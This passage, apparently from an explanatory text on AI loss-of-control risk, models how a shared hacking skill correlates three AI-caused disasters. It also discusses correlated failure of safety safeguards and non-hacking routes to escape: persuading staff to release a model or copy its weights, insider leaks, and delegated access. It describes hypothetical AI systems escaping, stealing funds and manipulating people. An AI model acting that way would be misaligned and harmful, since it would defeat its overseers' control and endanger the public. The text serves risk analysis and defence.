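0.3³ = 0.027,

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

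Now suppose that all three require the same hacking skill, which AI systems acquire with probability 0.5. If they do, each end follows with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Each still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. But the chance of all three is now

0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108,

and the chance of at least one is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468.

| Number of ends that occur | If independent | With a shared skill |
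|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 53.2% |
| One | 44.1% | 14.4% |
| Two | 18.9% | 21.6% |
| All three | 2.7% | 10.8% |

The shared skill makes it four times as likely that all three ends will occur, and also more likely that none will. Half the time, AI systems never acquire the skill and none of the ends occurs. The other half, each end is twice as likely as before. The shared skill makes the ends more likely to occur together without changing the average number that occur, which is 0.9 in both columns.

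Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses, whether or not the events are independent. If each end did $10 billion of damage, the expected total would be $9 billion in both columns. But this assumes that the damage from several events together equals the sum of what each would do alone. A government that could cope with a robbery or a water shortage might not cope with both while a rogue model was also loose on the internet, in which case the rise from 2.7% to 10.8% would matter a great deal.

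The shared skill also changes what people should conclude from an incident. If the ends share a skill, a robbery by an AI system shows that AI systems have it, and the probability of each of the other two ends rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the ends were independent, the robbery would be no evidence about the pumps. If the period passes without any of the three, the chance that the skill ever existed falls from 50% to about 6% (0.032 ÷ 0.532). That would be reassuring only if the AI systems had had a real opportunity to do all three.

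A measure that acts on the shared skill reduces the overall risk much more than one that acts on a single danger. Halving the chance that AI systems acquire the skill, from 0.5 to 0.25, also halves the chance of at least one disaster, from 46.8% to 23.4%. If Tarn and every other utility instead halved the chance of an attack on the pumps once the skill exists, from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of at least one disaster would fall only to 44.4%. The utilities should still do this to protect their towns' water.

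Relying on one shared safeguard has its own danger, however. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and nine of them add no protection. A classifier, a sandbox and a bank's login page that all depend on the same vulnerable program are closer to the second case than one would expect from counting the barriers.

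The numbers in the example are invented, and real hacking skill comes in degrees. The example also leaves out that achieving one end may help with another, as when an escaped model steals money to rent GPUs. That would make the disasters even more likely to occur together.

### Routes that need no hacking

The example's assumption that nothing can happen without hacking is too strong, because a model might persuade an employee to connect it to the internet or copy its weights. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities relevant to loss of control, and report that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived by AI-generated content as anyone else. They also raise the possibility that people who become attached to an AI system will try to free it from its restrictions because they think this is right, which would not require the system to deceive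 them.

Insiders can do the same damage for ordinary reasons such as money or a grudge. The leaks of weights from Meta and Mistral involved people who had received the files legitimately. A spy inside a laboratory could smuggle out a model that had never learned to hack, and a dishonest employee at an exchange could approve a theft.

The simplest route is access that somebody grants on purpose. ROME had the GPUs because its developers were training it on them. A company may give an agent a budget, a cloud account and permission to make payments because the agent would be of little use without them. Bengio and colleagues say the risk of losing control depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. A model with poor hacking skills could score badly on every cyber range and still be dangerous if it were deployed among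 critical systems with broad access and permissions.

Over a longer period, people might hand over so much control to AI systems that none would need to seize it. Chin describes a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy without any single decisive event. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control would be lost only if people also had no realistic way to take back the authority they had delegated. Cyber classifiers and patches are almost irrelevant to this danger because it doesn't involve hacking.

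These routes limit how much a defence against hacking can achieve. Suppose that each of the three ends in the example can also come about without hacking, with an independent probability of 0.1. The chance of at least one is then about 61%. If a perfect defence removed hacking altogether, the chance would fall to

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

That is a large improvement, but more than a quarter of the time something would still go wrong.

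Hacking can work against people who have refused access, while persuasion and delegation need somebody to agree. An employee can turn down a request, and Tarn can decide not to let an agent run its pumps at night. But if Tarn does give an agent the controls, the agent can do harm through a simple mistake that a test of its hacking skill would not have predicted.
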